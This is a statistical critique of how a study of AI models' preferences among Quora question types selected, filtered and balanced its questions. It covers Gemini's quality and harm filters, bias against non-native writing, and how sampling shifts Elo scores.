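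For the occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues calculate the uncertainty in each sector's average score from the uncertainty in its tasks' scores. This accounts for noise in the models' choices, but not for the chance that a different 20 tasks from the same sector would have had a different average.

Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers have often misunderstood Clark's criticism, and that carefully matching items across conditions greatly reduces the problem. For example, pairing each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency removes much of the variation that could cause a false result. The Quora study apparently matches its categories only by the number of questions in each, which doesn't make the categories any more comparable.

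A better statistical analysis can account for variation among questions by treating the 20 as a random sample from a larger population. But if a curator picked the questions by hand, that population contains only questions the curator would have accepted, so no standard error can account for the ones the curator would have rejected.

### The case for picking by hand

Wang and colleagues had good reason to use a curator, because some questions on Quora are too garbled to answer. If a model avoids "How I can do fix when not the working?", that isn't evidence of whether it likes troubleshooting. Including such questions would mix the models' preferences about types of help with their preference for well-written text.

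Leaving garbled questions in could also bias the comparison between categories. Suppose a model picks readable questions 60% of the time and garbled ones 30% of the time, whether they are about troubleshooting or relationships. If 5% of the troubleshooting questions and 25% of the relationship questions are garbled, the model's pick rates will be 58.5% and 52.5%. A reader could conclude that the model avoids giving relationship advice, when the garbled questions cause the whole gap. A curator can eliminate this false difference by removing the garbled questions from both categories.

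Even researchers who favour representative design accept some screening. Many of the studies that Dhami and colleagues reviewed invented cases by combining features mechanically, which can produce absurdities such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Dhami and colleagues recommend discarding unrealistic cases as an easy precaution, and found that only two of 76 studies with this design had done so. Those cases don't exist outside the experiment, but people do send garbled questions, so whether to remove them depends on the target population. Researchers can reasonably exclude them when studying which kinds of help models prefer to give, but not when studying how models respond to the requests they actually receive.

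Curation also reduces noise, although this is a weaker argument for it. Suppose readable questions within a category have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points, and a fifth of all questions are garbled and score 300 points lower on average. Including the garbled ones raises the variance from 22,500 to 36,900. Researchers would then need about 33 questions per category to match the precision of 20 readable ones. With the same pairing design, that means 1,485 comparisons per model instead of 900. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 running all their experiments, so they could probably have afforded the extra questions.

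The rule against niche subjects is harder to defend than the rules about grammar and clarity. A well-written question about how beekeepers in Slovenia prevent swarming is a good test of whether a model likes explaining how to do something. Many niche questions are also hard to answer with a quick search, which may be why people would ask a chatbot.

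## What do model-based quality and harmfulness filters remove?

Gemini 2.0 Flash discarded 5,595 of the 40,000 candidate questions before the curator saw any of them. A language model used as a filter may favour model-compatible questions, meaning those that language models can easily parse, classify and answer. "What causes inflation?" is an example. "his mum is staying with us AGAIN, 3 weeks this time, am i mad" is much less model-compatible, because the writer may want advice or just sympathy, and a good answer depends on facts that aren't in the question. If the models in the study also prefer to answer model-compatible questions, the filter will have biased the results.

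### The cleaning prompt

Wang and colleagues showed Gemini each question with the action type and theme it had assigned earlier. They told Gemini to check "Is this a question that could be readily answered?" and whether the action type and theme were relevant to the question, and to mark the question as trash if it failed either check. Gemini also had to mark a question as harmful if "answering the question would likely cause harm or violate content policies".

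The trash flag therefore covers both questions that nobody could answer and good questions that Gemini put in the wrong category. Gemini wrote a short reason for each verdict, and the researchers kept these reasons but didn't analyse them. Sorting the reasons would show how many trash questions fall into each group.

The prompt gives no examples of trash or harmful questions and doesn't define "readily" or specify whose content policies apply, so the filtering depended on Gemini's own interpretation.

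### Counting the flags

Gemini flagged 5,319 questions as trash and 1,864 as harmful, which is 1,588 more flags than the 5,595 questions removed. If Gemini checked every question for both, then 1,588 questions were flagged as both, 3,731 only as trash, and 276 only as harmful.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | 1,588 | 3,731 | 5,319 |
| Not trash | 276 | 34,405 | 34,681 |
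| Total | 1,864 | 38,136 | 40,000 |

Only 276 questions were removed for harm alone. Gemini labeled 85% of the harmful questions (1,588) as trash, compared with 10% of the others. If the two flags were unrelated, about 248 questions would have both. The overlap could be larger than 1,588, because Gemini may have returned no verdict on some questions and the researchers may have dropped those too.

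Gemini may have rated harmful questions as not readily answerable because it would refuse them, or many of them may have been insults or obscene jokes that nobody could answer. Switching off the harmfulness filter alone would have returned only 276 questions to a pool of 34,405, so researchers who wanted to study how models handle risky questions would also have to change the quality filter.

The earlier formula for selection bias can be rewritten in terms of the questions a filter removes:

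average of kept questions − average of all questions = share removed × (average of kept − average of removed)

Gemini removed 14% of the questions. If the removed questions would have scored an average of 300 Elo points lower than the kept ones, the filter raised the overall average by 42 points. That is modest next to the 600-point spread between the most and least preferred types. But the removal rate may differ a lot between types, and Wang and colleagues report only the overall rate. If Gemini removed 40% of relationship questions and 5% of concept questions, and the 300-point difference held within each type, their averages would rise by 120 and 15 points, changing the gap between them by 105 points.

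### Which questions can a model readily answer?

"Readily answered" can mean that a question has a short, correct answer, or only that someone could write a useful response. "What is the capital of Peru?" meets both definitions. "Why won't my laptop charge?" has no single answer unless the question includes the model and the symptoms, though a list of things to try would help. "Should I leave him?" is even harder to answer. A filter that required a short, correct answer would remove many troubleshooting and relationship questions and hardly any factual ones.

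The 20 tested models disagreed a lot when they labelled the 514 questions for related features. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for question quality and 0.42 for how helpful an answer could be. Two models gave a question the same quality label only 59% of the time. Two filters would disagree less often, because quality had four levels, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to agree on than a choice between "good" and "excellent". Most questions people type into Quora are probably answerable by anyone's standard, so the disagreement matters mainly for borderline cases.

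Wang and colleagues found that models favour questions where an answer could be very helpful over those where it couldn't, by 204 Elo points. Questions that nobody can readily answer presumably belong mostly to the second group, so the filter probably removed questions that models would have avoided. This would make the remaining questions more attractive to models on average, and more alike.

### Good questions with bad labels

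When Gemini detected a wrong label, it discarded the question instead of correcting the label. This disproportionately removes types of question that are hard to classify.

Suppose Gemini labels 95% of concept questions correctly but only 80% of relationship questions, because people mix their relationship problems with problems about money, work or health. Suppose also that in the cleaning step it detects 80% of its wrong labels and mistakenly rejects 2% of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 answerable questions of each type, it would discard 5.9% of the concept questions (40 mislabeled and 19 correctly labeled) and 17.6% of the relationship questions (160 mislabeled and 16 correctly labeled).

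Wang and colleagues took 20 questions of each type, so losing some relationship questions changes which ones are in the study, but not how many. A question such as "My husband's laptop keeps crashing because of what he downloads, how do I fix it without a fight?" is partly troubleshooting and partly relationship advice, and is more likely to be lost than a question that is clearly one or the other.

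Removing mixed questions can exaggerate the difference between types. Suppose pure troubleshooting questions score 150, pure relationship questions score −100, and mixed ones score 25. If a fifth of the questions in each type are mixed, the averages are 125 and −75, a gap of 200 points. Without the mixed questions, the gap is 250. Researchers asking which type models prefer might want the 250-point gap, since it compares the types in their pure form, but those studying how models treat the questions people actually ask would want the 200-point gap.

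The real loss may be smaller than in this example, because Gemini only had to check that the labels were "relevant", and relationship advice is a relevant label even for a question that is half about a laptop. But Gemini checked two labels for each question, so a question could fail on either one.

Using the same model for both steps is also a problem because Gemini may misread a question the same way twice and approve its own mistake. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that language models taking tests they had written tended to repeat the errors in their own answer keys, and so got credit for wrong answers. Gemini's cleaning step should therefore catch occasional errors better than consistent ones. If Gemini always classifies "Why does my wife go quiet when I mention money?" as a request to explain a concept, the question stays in the pool under the wrong type unless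 the curator notices.

### Do language models mark down informal and non-native writing?

Style may have affected Gemini's verdicts even though Wang and colleagues didn't ask it to judge style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 maths problems, 20 Python tasks and 20 essay prompts. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One of the informal maths answers ends with "boom x = 4". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to take off points for grammar, style or informal language.

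On essays, they took off points anyway. Llama deducted 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors. Qwen deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 for the same features. In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant penalty, of 0.40 points.

Some of the essay penalty may be fair, since it's difficult to rewrite an argument in slang without weakening it, and Jadhav and colleagues didn't have people grade the rewritten versions separately to check. The task is also quite different from filtering, because a question on Quora has no argument to grade. But style affected the models' grades mainly in subjects where grading required judgement, rather than those with a clear standard for a right answer. It's fairly clear whether a factual lookup can be readily answered, and much less clear for relationship advice, so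 an informal style may hurt relationship questions more.

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) tested something closer to the filter's task, using 145 emails by learners of Japanese, each paired with a native speaker's rewrite with the same content. Six language models rated the writer of each version on a five-point scale for nine qualities, three of which ("fluent", "clear" and "precise") made up a fluency score. All six models gave the learners lower fluency scores, with a difference of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4. They also rated the learners as less competent and less warm, though nothing in the prompt identified them as learners.

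The same study had 1,536 native speakers rate emails, and their fluency gap was even larger, at 1.11 points. This matters for the Quora study because a person checked the questions after Gemini did. If human readers also mark down non-native writing, the curator would have added to the filter's bias instead of correcting it. Human raters marked down all learners about equally, whereas every model's ratings varied with the learner's native language.

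A filter rejects only the lowest-rated questions, so a modest difference in average ratings between groups can greatly change whose questions are rejected. Suppose clarity ratings follow a bell curve and the filter rejects the least clear 10% of native speakers' questions. If non-native speakers' questions are rated half a standard deviation lower on average, the same cut-off rejects 22% of them.

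Language models are also biased against people who write in dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with standard German translations. It presented the two versions to ten models as samples from different writers and asked which adjectives or jobs suited each writer. The models linked the dialect writers to traits such as being careless or uneducated, and in one task Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave them the jobs that require less education. This is weaker evidence about filtering, because the models had to compare two people, and a model could label a writer uneducated and still rate the question as easy to answer.

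None of these studies tested English questions on a site like Quora, where many writers are not native speakers. Wang and colleagues' label for culturally specific questions has separate levels for only two countries, the United States and India, which suggests that questions about India are common. A filter biased against Indian English would tend to remove them. Gemini's filter can't have removed all non-native writing, though. Some of the 514 questions in the feature analysis passed it despite having grammar that models labelled "non-native" or even "broken".

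### False alarms about harm

A harmfulness filter can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. False alarms are the main concern here because they remove ordinary questions. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the Quora study, took 30,000 news-site comments that human annotators had judged harmless and asked GPT-4o whether each was toxic. They tried both a yes-or-no question and a rating from 1 to 5.

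| How GPT-4o gave its verdict | Flagged, of 1,381 comments with offensive words | Flagged, of 28,619 comments without | Share of all comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 674 (49%) | 1,589 (5.6%) | 7.5% |
| Rating of 3 or more | 1,043 (76%) | 4,351 (15.2%) | 18.0% |
| Rating of 4 or more | 241 (17%) | 261 (0.9%) | 1.7% |

Offensive words make a false alarm more likely, but most comments don't contain any, so comments without offensive words still account for 70% of the false alarms in the yes-or-no test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, flagged the comment "Yes you are."

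The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the cut-off. Counting a rating of 3 as toxic flags more than ten times as many harmless comments as requiring a 4. In a yes-or-no test, the cut-off is internal to the model, so the researcher can't see it. Wang and colleagues used a yes-or-no test for the Quora questions. With ratings, they could have checked how much the pool depends on the cut-off.

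A comment's topic can also affect whether a model flags it. Wang, Yu and colleagues put an introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 2.1% of the comments when the introduction said that a Republican had made the comment in a discussion about politics, and 1.0% when it said that someone had made it in a discussion about "something". For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were closer, at 0.76% and 0.60%. If Gemini behaves similarly, political questions are slightly less likely to pass the filter than equally harmless questions about gardening.

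These results don't apply directly to the Quora filter, because toxicity is a property of the comment, while Gemini had to judge the effect of answering. "Why are my neighbours such idiots?" is rude but safe to answer, whereas an answer to the polite question "How much ibuprofen is too much?" could save a life or help someone take an overdose. A filter for harmful answers is therefore likely to make more mistakes on questions about subjects such as medicine, drugs, weapons and self-harm than on questions that are merely rude.

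Even if all 1,864 of Gemini's harm flags were mistakes, it would have flagged only about 5% of harmless questions, less than the 7.5% of harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged. The real rate is probably much lower, since Quora gets some harmful questions. Almost all of the questions flagged as harmful were also flagged as trash, so correcting mistaken harm flags would restore few of them unless the trash flags changed too.

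### Would another filter remove the same questions?

Harm filters can differ in which questions they remove, so it matters which one a study uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used web pages that mention well-known people to test seven filters of the kind that AI developers use to clean training data. Three of them were classifiers, small programs trained to recognise toxic text. These flagged 459, 2,155 and 2,649 sentences, and the second flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the third did.

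The filters also removed different kinds of text. One word list most often matched sexual words, such as "porn" and "nude". A second list, based on a database of hate speech, mostly caught words about race and sexuality, but one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to". A filter that used this list would remove many harmless questions about relationships but almost none about, for example, printers. One of the classifiers removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of the mentions of Western men.

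Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested whether quality filters remove harmful text. One of their quality filters removed about 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Gemini, by contrast, was much more likely to label a question trash if it also labeled it harmful. The difference may arise because Gemini gave both labels in the same reply, and because a language model may count a refusal as a failure to answer. The quality filters on web pages only measured how closely a text resembled pages from trusted sources.

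Modern language models also disagree about what is harmful, although models like Gemini are less crude than word lists and small classifiers. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech and found systematic differences in their thresholds for flagging content about 125 groups of people. For example, some sentences used a slur but said something positive about the group. According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation system treated these as harmful, while others judged them by their overall sentiment.

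The closest evidence comes from the 20 models' labels of how risky it would be to answer each of the 514 Quora questions. On average, two models gave the same label to 70% of the questions, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57. The models chose among three risk levels, and the most obviously harmful questions had already been removed, so agreement on the full set of candidates would probably be higher. Still, a filter from another company would very likely have kept some of the questions that Gemini discarded. A study could find out which ones by using several filters.

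The labels also show that Gemini didn't remove every risky question. The models that later chose between the 514 questions labelled some of them high-risk, and a few were labelled obscene. But 94% of the obscenity labels were "none", so the study provides little information about how models respond to obscene questions.

### Does a filter favour its own model family?

The 20 models in the study didn't include Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they did include three others from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a filter keeps questions that suit its own family, these three might have had an unusually attractive set of questions to choose from.

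Yuan and colleagues found this kind of favouritism in tests written by language models. They had seven models write tests in maths and language understanding, and then had every model take every test. They divided each model's score by the group's average score, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on human-written tests. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher when a model took its own maths test and 0.058 higher when it took its own language test. A model that was exactly average on the human-written maths test would score about 10% above average on its own.

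To find out why, they tested three possible causes separately. They had each model paraphrase questions from the human tests, to see whether it did better on text in its own style. They had a different model, o3-mini, rewrite and answer each model's questions, so that only the choice of subject matter came from the original model. They also had each model write the answer key for the human questions. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in maths and 80% in language understanding. Subject matter accounted for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%.

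The largest of these causes doesn't apply to a preference study, because there is no answer key. Gemini did give each question an action type, but the models never saw it and nobody graded their answers against it. Style should also have a smaller effect, because people wrote the questions and Gemini could only accept or reject them. Gemini may still have kept questions whose subjects and styles suit Gemini models.

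*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the effect would be small. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and then translated each other's texts into English. When Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the translations, it ranked itself 0.26 places higher, out of three, than the other two models ranked it. When it only wrote the texts and a separate program judged the translations, its advantage fell to 0.12 places. Claude's fell from 0.55 to 0.09. Writing the material gives a model some advantage, but judging the results often gives it more, and the Quora filter did neither. The paper also reports that models write less distinctively in languages with plenty of training data, such as English.

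The small share of questions removed further limits the effect. If Gemini models preferred the kept questions to the discarded ones by 350 Elo points, and other models preferred them by 300, removing 14% of questions would raise the average score by 49 points for Gemini models and 42 for the others. The seven-point difference would be almost impossible to see in the results, though it could be larger for types of question where Gemini discarded a bigger share.

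Researchers could test this directly by pairing questions that Gemini kept with discarded ones of the same type and having all 20 models choose between them. If the three Gemini models favoured the kept questions more than the other 17 did, that would be evidence of a family effect. Three models are too few to detect a small difference, so it would help to add Gemini 2.0 Flash itself and to repeat the test with a filter from another company.

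Favouritism is more likely in the leisure questions than in the filtered ones. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the leisure questions and was also one of the models choosing between them, so any preference for its own style could affect its choices. The essays behind the questions came from all 20 models, which should spread some of the advantage among them.

### Reasons to filter anyway

"AI Revealed Preferences" required models to answer the questions they chose and published the answers. Without a harmfulness filter, about nine of 200 randomly chosen questions would have had a harm flag. With nine pairs per question and 20 models, those nine questions would have appeared in up to 1,620 trials. Some of the answers could have been dangerous to publish, and asking for them might have broken the AI companies' terms of use.

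Refusals could also distort the comparison between question types. Suppose a model picks ordinary ethical questions half the time but never picks a question it would refuse to answer. If it would refuse a tenth of the ethical questions, its pick rate for the whole type falls to 45%, a drop of about 35 Elo points. A reader might conclude that the model dislikes ethical questions in general, when it only avoids the harmful ones.

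However, avoiding harmful questions is itself a preference, perhaps one of the strongest that models have. Whether to remove these questions depends on the target population, as it does for garbled questions.

The case for removing unanswerable questions is the same as for the curator's rejection of garbled ones. Throwing out a question because its label is wrong is harder to defend. Wrong labels would make the comparison between types less accurate, so the researchers couldn't ignore them, but a person or a second model could have corrected the label and kept the question.

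## What changes when every type of question is equally represented?

Wang and colleagues included 20 questions of each type in their study, however common the type is on Quora. This makes the types easy to compare. It also means the average question in the study differs from the average question on Quora, so any result that depends on an average may change.

### Why researchers balance categories

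Suppose the nine types of question in a pool make up 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3% of it. If researchers draw 180 questions at random, they will get about 72 of the most common type and about five of each of the two rarest. The table shows the standard error of each type's average score, assuming that scores within a type have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points, as in the earlier example.

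| Type's share of the pool | Questions in a random 180 | Standard error | Questions in a balanced 180 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72 | 18 | 20 | 34 |
| 20% | 36 | 25 | 20 | 34 |
| 10% | 18 | 35 | 20 | 34 |
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 20 | 34 |
| 4% | 7 | 57 | 20 | 34 |
| 3% | 5 | 67 | 20 | 34 |

Balancing makes estimates for the common types somewhat less precise, but improves precision for the rare types by more. The researchers would need to draw about 670 questions at random to get 20 of each of the rarest types. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* likewise explains that every figure in its usage statistics comes from one sample of 100,000 messages a month, so figures for small groups, such as messages on one topic from one US state, vary more.

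Balancing is usually an inefficient way to estimate an average over the whole pool. The researchers can weight each type by its share of the pool afterwards, but in this example the weighted average from 180 balanced questions would be only as precise as the average from 88 questions drawn at their natural frequency.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) found a similar loss of efficiency using MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The simulation drew questions until they established that Llama 3 70B was better than Mixtral 8x7B, with each subject weighted by its number of questions. This took a median of 33,085 draws when every subject was sampled equally, and 25,485 when subjects were sampled in proportion to their size. But in a made-up example where the largest category was the least variable, proportional sampling gave an estimate with about 6% more variance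 than equal sampling. The best design for estimating an average, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, takes more questions from categories that are large, variable or both.

Researchers often combine balancing with a quality filter. An early example is BenchBuilder, a pipeline that Li, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 to turn prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, into a difficult test. A language model scored each prompt on seven qualities, including how specific and complex it was. The researchers grouped the prompts by topic, dropped topics with low average scores, and took two prompts from each of 250 topics. The resulting test gives each included topic equal weight, however many people ask about it, and leaves out topics where people mostly write vague or simple prompts. This suits a test meant to separate strong models from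 weak ones, but the results can't show how well a model handles typical requests.

### Equal shares of what?

Wang and colleagues balanced only nine of their 28 action types. Covering all 28 would have taken 560 questions. Comparing every type with every other type 20 times would then have taken 7,560 trials per model instead of 900. But 2,520 trials would have been enough if each question had been compared with nine randomly chosen others, the same number as in the actual study.

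The meaning of "equal" also depends on how researchers divide the questions. If Gemini's list had split how-to questions into cooking and repairs, how-to questions would have filled 40 places instead of 20. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) sorted 839,000 questions from 54 AI benchmarks into six broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. A sample with equal numbers from each narrow subject would probably be unbalanced across the broad ones, because some broad subjects contain more narrow ones than others.

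Balancing questions on one label can leave them very unbalanced on another, such as effort, where Gemini rated less than 1% of the candidates as high. A study that balanced effort instead could have taken 60 questions from each level, which would show much more clearly whether models avoid hard questions. But a third of its questions would then be high-effort, so its average question would be much harder than the average candidate.

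### What would the natural frequencies be?

The obvious alternative is to keep each type at its natural frequency, but Wang and colleagues don't report how common the 28 types are, and their released data can't be used to work this out. The released Quora questions have action-type labels, but counting them would only show how the curator and a language model chose the questions. It would be better to run Wang and colleagues' labelling script on 2,000 random questions from the corpus. For a type that makes up 10% of the corpus, this would estimate its share to within about 1.3 percentage points.

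Even those shares would only describe the file that Quora released in 2017, and Quora warned against treating that file as representative of the site. Quora didn't say how many non-duplicate pairs it had added, but O'Reilly's *TensorFlow Deep Learning Projects* lists 255,045 non-duplicate pairs and 149,306 duplicates in the final file. Since Quora started with more duplicates than non-duplicates, it must have added at least 105,000 non-duplicate pairs, about a quarter of the file, unless it also removed some duplicates.

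The sampling left patterns in the data. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that simple features unrelated to the questions' content predicted suspiciously well whether a pair was a duplicate. This is a good reason not to treat the file as a random sample, though it doesn't show that relationship questions are too rare or too common in it.

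Even in a complete copy of Quora, counting pages would give personal questions more weight than counting readers would. Quora aims to have one page for each distinct question, so "What is inflation?" has one page even if thousands of people have typed it in. A question about one person's marriage also has one page, but perhaps only a few readers.

Chatbot traffic is the most relevant standard for many readers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. People most often ask for practical advice, at 28.1% of the total, while only 4.6% of requests are for help with code (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). People seek information in about one message in five and ask for help with writing roughly as often (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). Another 7.8% of messages involve images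 and other media (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026).

Writing and media together account for more than a quarter of these messages, and neither has a clear counterpart among the nine Quora types. People ask ChatGPT to draft a complaint to their landlord, but few would ask strangers on Quora to do it. Reweighting the Quora questions can't represent those requests, because the study contains no questions like them.

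These figures also exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and OpenAI notes that the data probably under-represents business and technical uses. A model used mostly to write software for companies would have a very different natural mix.

The share of each type of question also depends on whether a study counts messages or conversations. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of US volunteers shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and researchers sorted 3.4 million of them into 28 subjects. Health was the largest, at about one conversation in ten. Someone who sends 40 messages about a breakup in one conversation adds 40 to OpenAI's count and one to the Rutgers count. The Rutgers subjects also don't match Gemini's action types, since "How do I lower my cholesterol?" is a health question by subject and a how-to question by type.

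Equal representation may be close to real use for at least one type of question. Recommendation questions make up 10% of the full set of 200, and *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026) reports a figure fairly close to that. The two match only roughly, because people also ask for recommendations of free things, and someone who intends to buy a phone may only want to know its battery life.

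Natural frequencies also change over time. Writing's share of ChatGPT requests fell by 13 percentage points in about two years, and the share for media rose after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. Researchers who weight their results by chatbot use should therefore state whose use they mean and from what period.

### Gaps between types

Researchers who only want to know which of two question types a model prefers may not need to sample questions at their natural frequencies. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so if concept explanation leads relationship advice by 300 points, adding a thousand troubleshooting questions shouldn't change that lead.

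This is only true if the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices. Suppose a language model is split evenly between concept questions and how-to questions. It picks concept questions over ethical questions 75% of the time, but is split evenly between how-to and ethical questions. No set of three scores can reproduce this pattern, so the fitted scores will be a compromise, and the compromise depends on the mix:

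- With no ethical questions in the study, concept and how-to questions have equal scores.
- With equal numbers of comparisons between each pair of types, concept questions lead how-to questions by about 60 points.
- As comparisons with ethical questions come to dominate the data, the lead approaches 191 points.

Equal representation helps when the scores are a compromise between different comparisons, because each question type is compared with every other type equally often. A type's score then summarises its results against a known set of types, all weighted equally. In a study that sampled questions at their natural frequency, the score would mostly reflect results against the one or two most common types.

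### Where zero falls

The zero point depends on the mix of questions even if the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Wang and colleagues' scores average zero across the questions in the study, so adding an attractive type lowers every other score. Suppose nine types average 0 and the researchers add a tenth that scores 600. The new average is 60, so every score drops by 60, and a type that scored +40 now scores −20, even though the AI still makes the same choices among the original nine types.

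In "AI Revealed Preferences", including the leisure questions lowers the scores of the questions people actually asked, because nearly every model prefers leisure questions to all nine real types, often by hundreds of points.

Using natural frequencies would also move the zero point. The next table shows this with made-up scores for the nine types from the start of this section. In the last column, every question in the pool counts equally, so common types have more influence on the average.

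| Share of the pool | Score if each type counts equally | Score if each question counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +200 | +95 |
| 20% | +150 | +45 |
| 10% | +50 | −55 |
| 10% | +50 | −55 |
| 5% | 0 | −105 |
| 5% | −50 | −155 |
| 4% | −50 | −155 |
| 3% | −150 | −255 |
| 3% | −200 | −305 |

Two types switch from positive to negative because the model likes the most common types. If it disliked them, the shift would go the other way. The order of the types and the gaps between them stay the same.

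Wang and colleagues' charts show positive scores ("preference") in red and negative scores ("avoidance") in blue. A question type that scores near zero could easily change colour if the study had a different mix of questions. Ethical judgments and recommendations are less likely to change, since their scores are strongly negative in all 20 models. But even a strongly negative score doesn't show that the model would rather not answer such questions, because the trials never offer that choice.

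The mix matters even more to someone who wants to know how often a deployed model has to do work it likes less. In this example, four of the nine question types score below zero. They make up only 15% of the pool but 44% of the balanced version, so someone relying on the balanced version might overestimate how often the model faces unappealing questions.

Balance should matter less for the occupational tasks. Wang and colleagues kept 180 of the 220 tasks, so a sector with 20 tasks went from 9.1% of the total to 11.1%. Their finding that manufacturing and health care score near zero would probably hold with the original mix of tasks. But a mix that matched the actual economy could give a different zero point.

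### Missing pairs of the same type

Wang and colleagues represent every type equally, and they also never compare two questions of the same type. If the nine types have the shares in the table, about 23% of random pairs drawn at natural frequency would contain two questions of the same type. Pairs from the most common type would make up 16% of all pairs (40% × 40%), and pairs from the next most common would make up 4% (20% × 20%).

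Leaving out pairs of same-type questions probably makes preferences look stronger, because two troubleshooting questions are likely to be closer in appeal than a troubleshooting question and an ethical one. Wang and colleagues measure strength by how far the model's predicted chance of picking a question is from 50%, averaged over all the pairs they tested. A model that picks one question 80% of the time has a strength of 0.30 for that pair. If pairs of different types have an average strength of 0.30 and pairs of the same type have 0.15, including same-type pairs as often as they naturally occur lowers the average to about 0.27. The drop is small, though it would be larger if one type dominated the pool.

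Cycles should become more common when same-type pairs are included. A model's choices form a cycle if it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the model likes three questions equally and chooses at random, its choices will form a cycle 25% of the time. If it picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a cycle only 7.5% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' study, the three questions are always of different types. At the natural frequencies in this example, 54% of random trios would include at least two questions of the same type, so the model would more often choose between similar questions.

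"AI Revealed Preferences" therefore probably makes models look more consistent than a random sample of questions would. It's still useful to know how consistently models choose between different types of help, as long as readers don't generalize the result to all questions.

### Does the mix matter in capability tests?

Tests of what models can do provide more evidence on this problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* built English and Korean tests of 1,000 questions in four ways and gave them to 15 models. It drew questions at random, stratified them by subject, or copied the subject mix of either Chatbot Arena or MixEval, a test assembled from existing benchmarks to match what real users ask. It repeated this 100 times.

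On average, a model's English score varied by 3.4 percentage points depending on the method, and its Korean score by 5.0. The researchers also compared each model's ranks under every pair of methods and found a statistically significant difference in 53% of the English comparisons. With 100 repetitions, however, even a small shift in average rank can be statistically significant. The leaderboard could stay broadly the same while individual models moved.

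The same researchers found larger changes when they compared subjects directly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in one order on science questions and in the opposite order on questions about art and sports. This comparison replaces one subject entirely with another, so a more modest reweighting should reverse fewer pairs.

The four methods also show how hard it is to copy real use. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MixEval, although both are supposed to reflect what people ask. Fewer than 0.3% of MixEval's questions test values, so a preference study with the same mix would contain hardly any ethical judgments.

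Hait found that 15 models ranked in the same order on MMLU whether its 57 subjects were weighted equally, by number of questions, or with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The top model, Llama 3 70B, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, respectively.

These results are compatible. Hait points out that the three weightings are deliberately close, and the models were often far apart, with a gap of about ten points between the top two. Reweighting can also reverse the order of two models only if each is better than the other at something. The 31 pairs whose order changes from science to art and sports meet that condition, but Llama 3 70B beat the second-placed model in all 57 subjects, so no weighting of subjects could have reversed their order.

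In a preference study, however, researchers mostly rank types of question, and changing the mix of questions doesn't change that ranking if the Bradley–Terry model fits. The closer parallel is with results that rank the language models themselves, for example by how strong their preferences are. Suppose model X has an average preference strength of 0.30 on pairs of different types and 0.10 on pairs of the same type, while model Y has 0.28 and 0.20. X ranks first in a study that only compares different types. If 23% of the pairs are of the same type, X's average falls to 0.25 and Y's to 0.26, so Y ranks first.

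## Which reported preferences could the choice of questions have affected?

Wang and colleagues' choice of questions probably made several preferences look weaker than they would across the whole Quora corpus, and may have made others look stronger. They don't report results for unfiltered questions, so every direction of bias in this table is inferred from how they selected the questions. "Too small" means closer to zero than the result would be without the selection.

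| Finding | Reported result | Likely effect of the selection | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between human-written types | Recommendations and ethical judgments strongly negative in all 20 models | Could go either way | Low |
| Preference for well-written questions | Present in all 20 models | Too small | Fairly high |
| Preference for questions where an answer could help a lot | +204 Elo | Too small | Moderate |
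| Avoidance of risky questions | −120 Elo | Too small | High |
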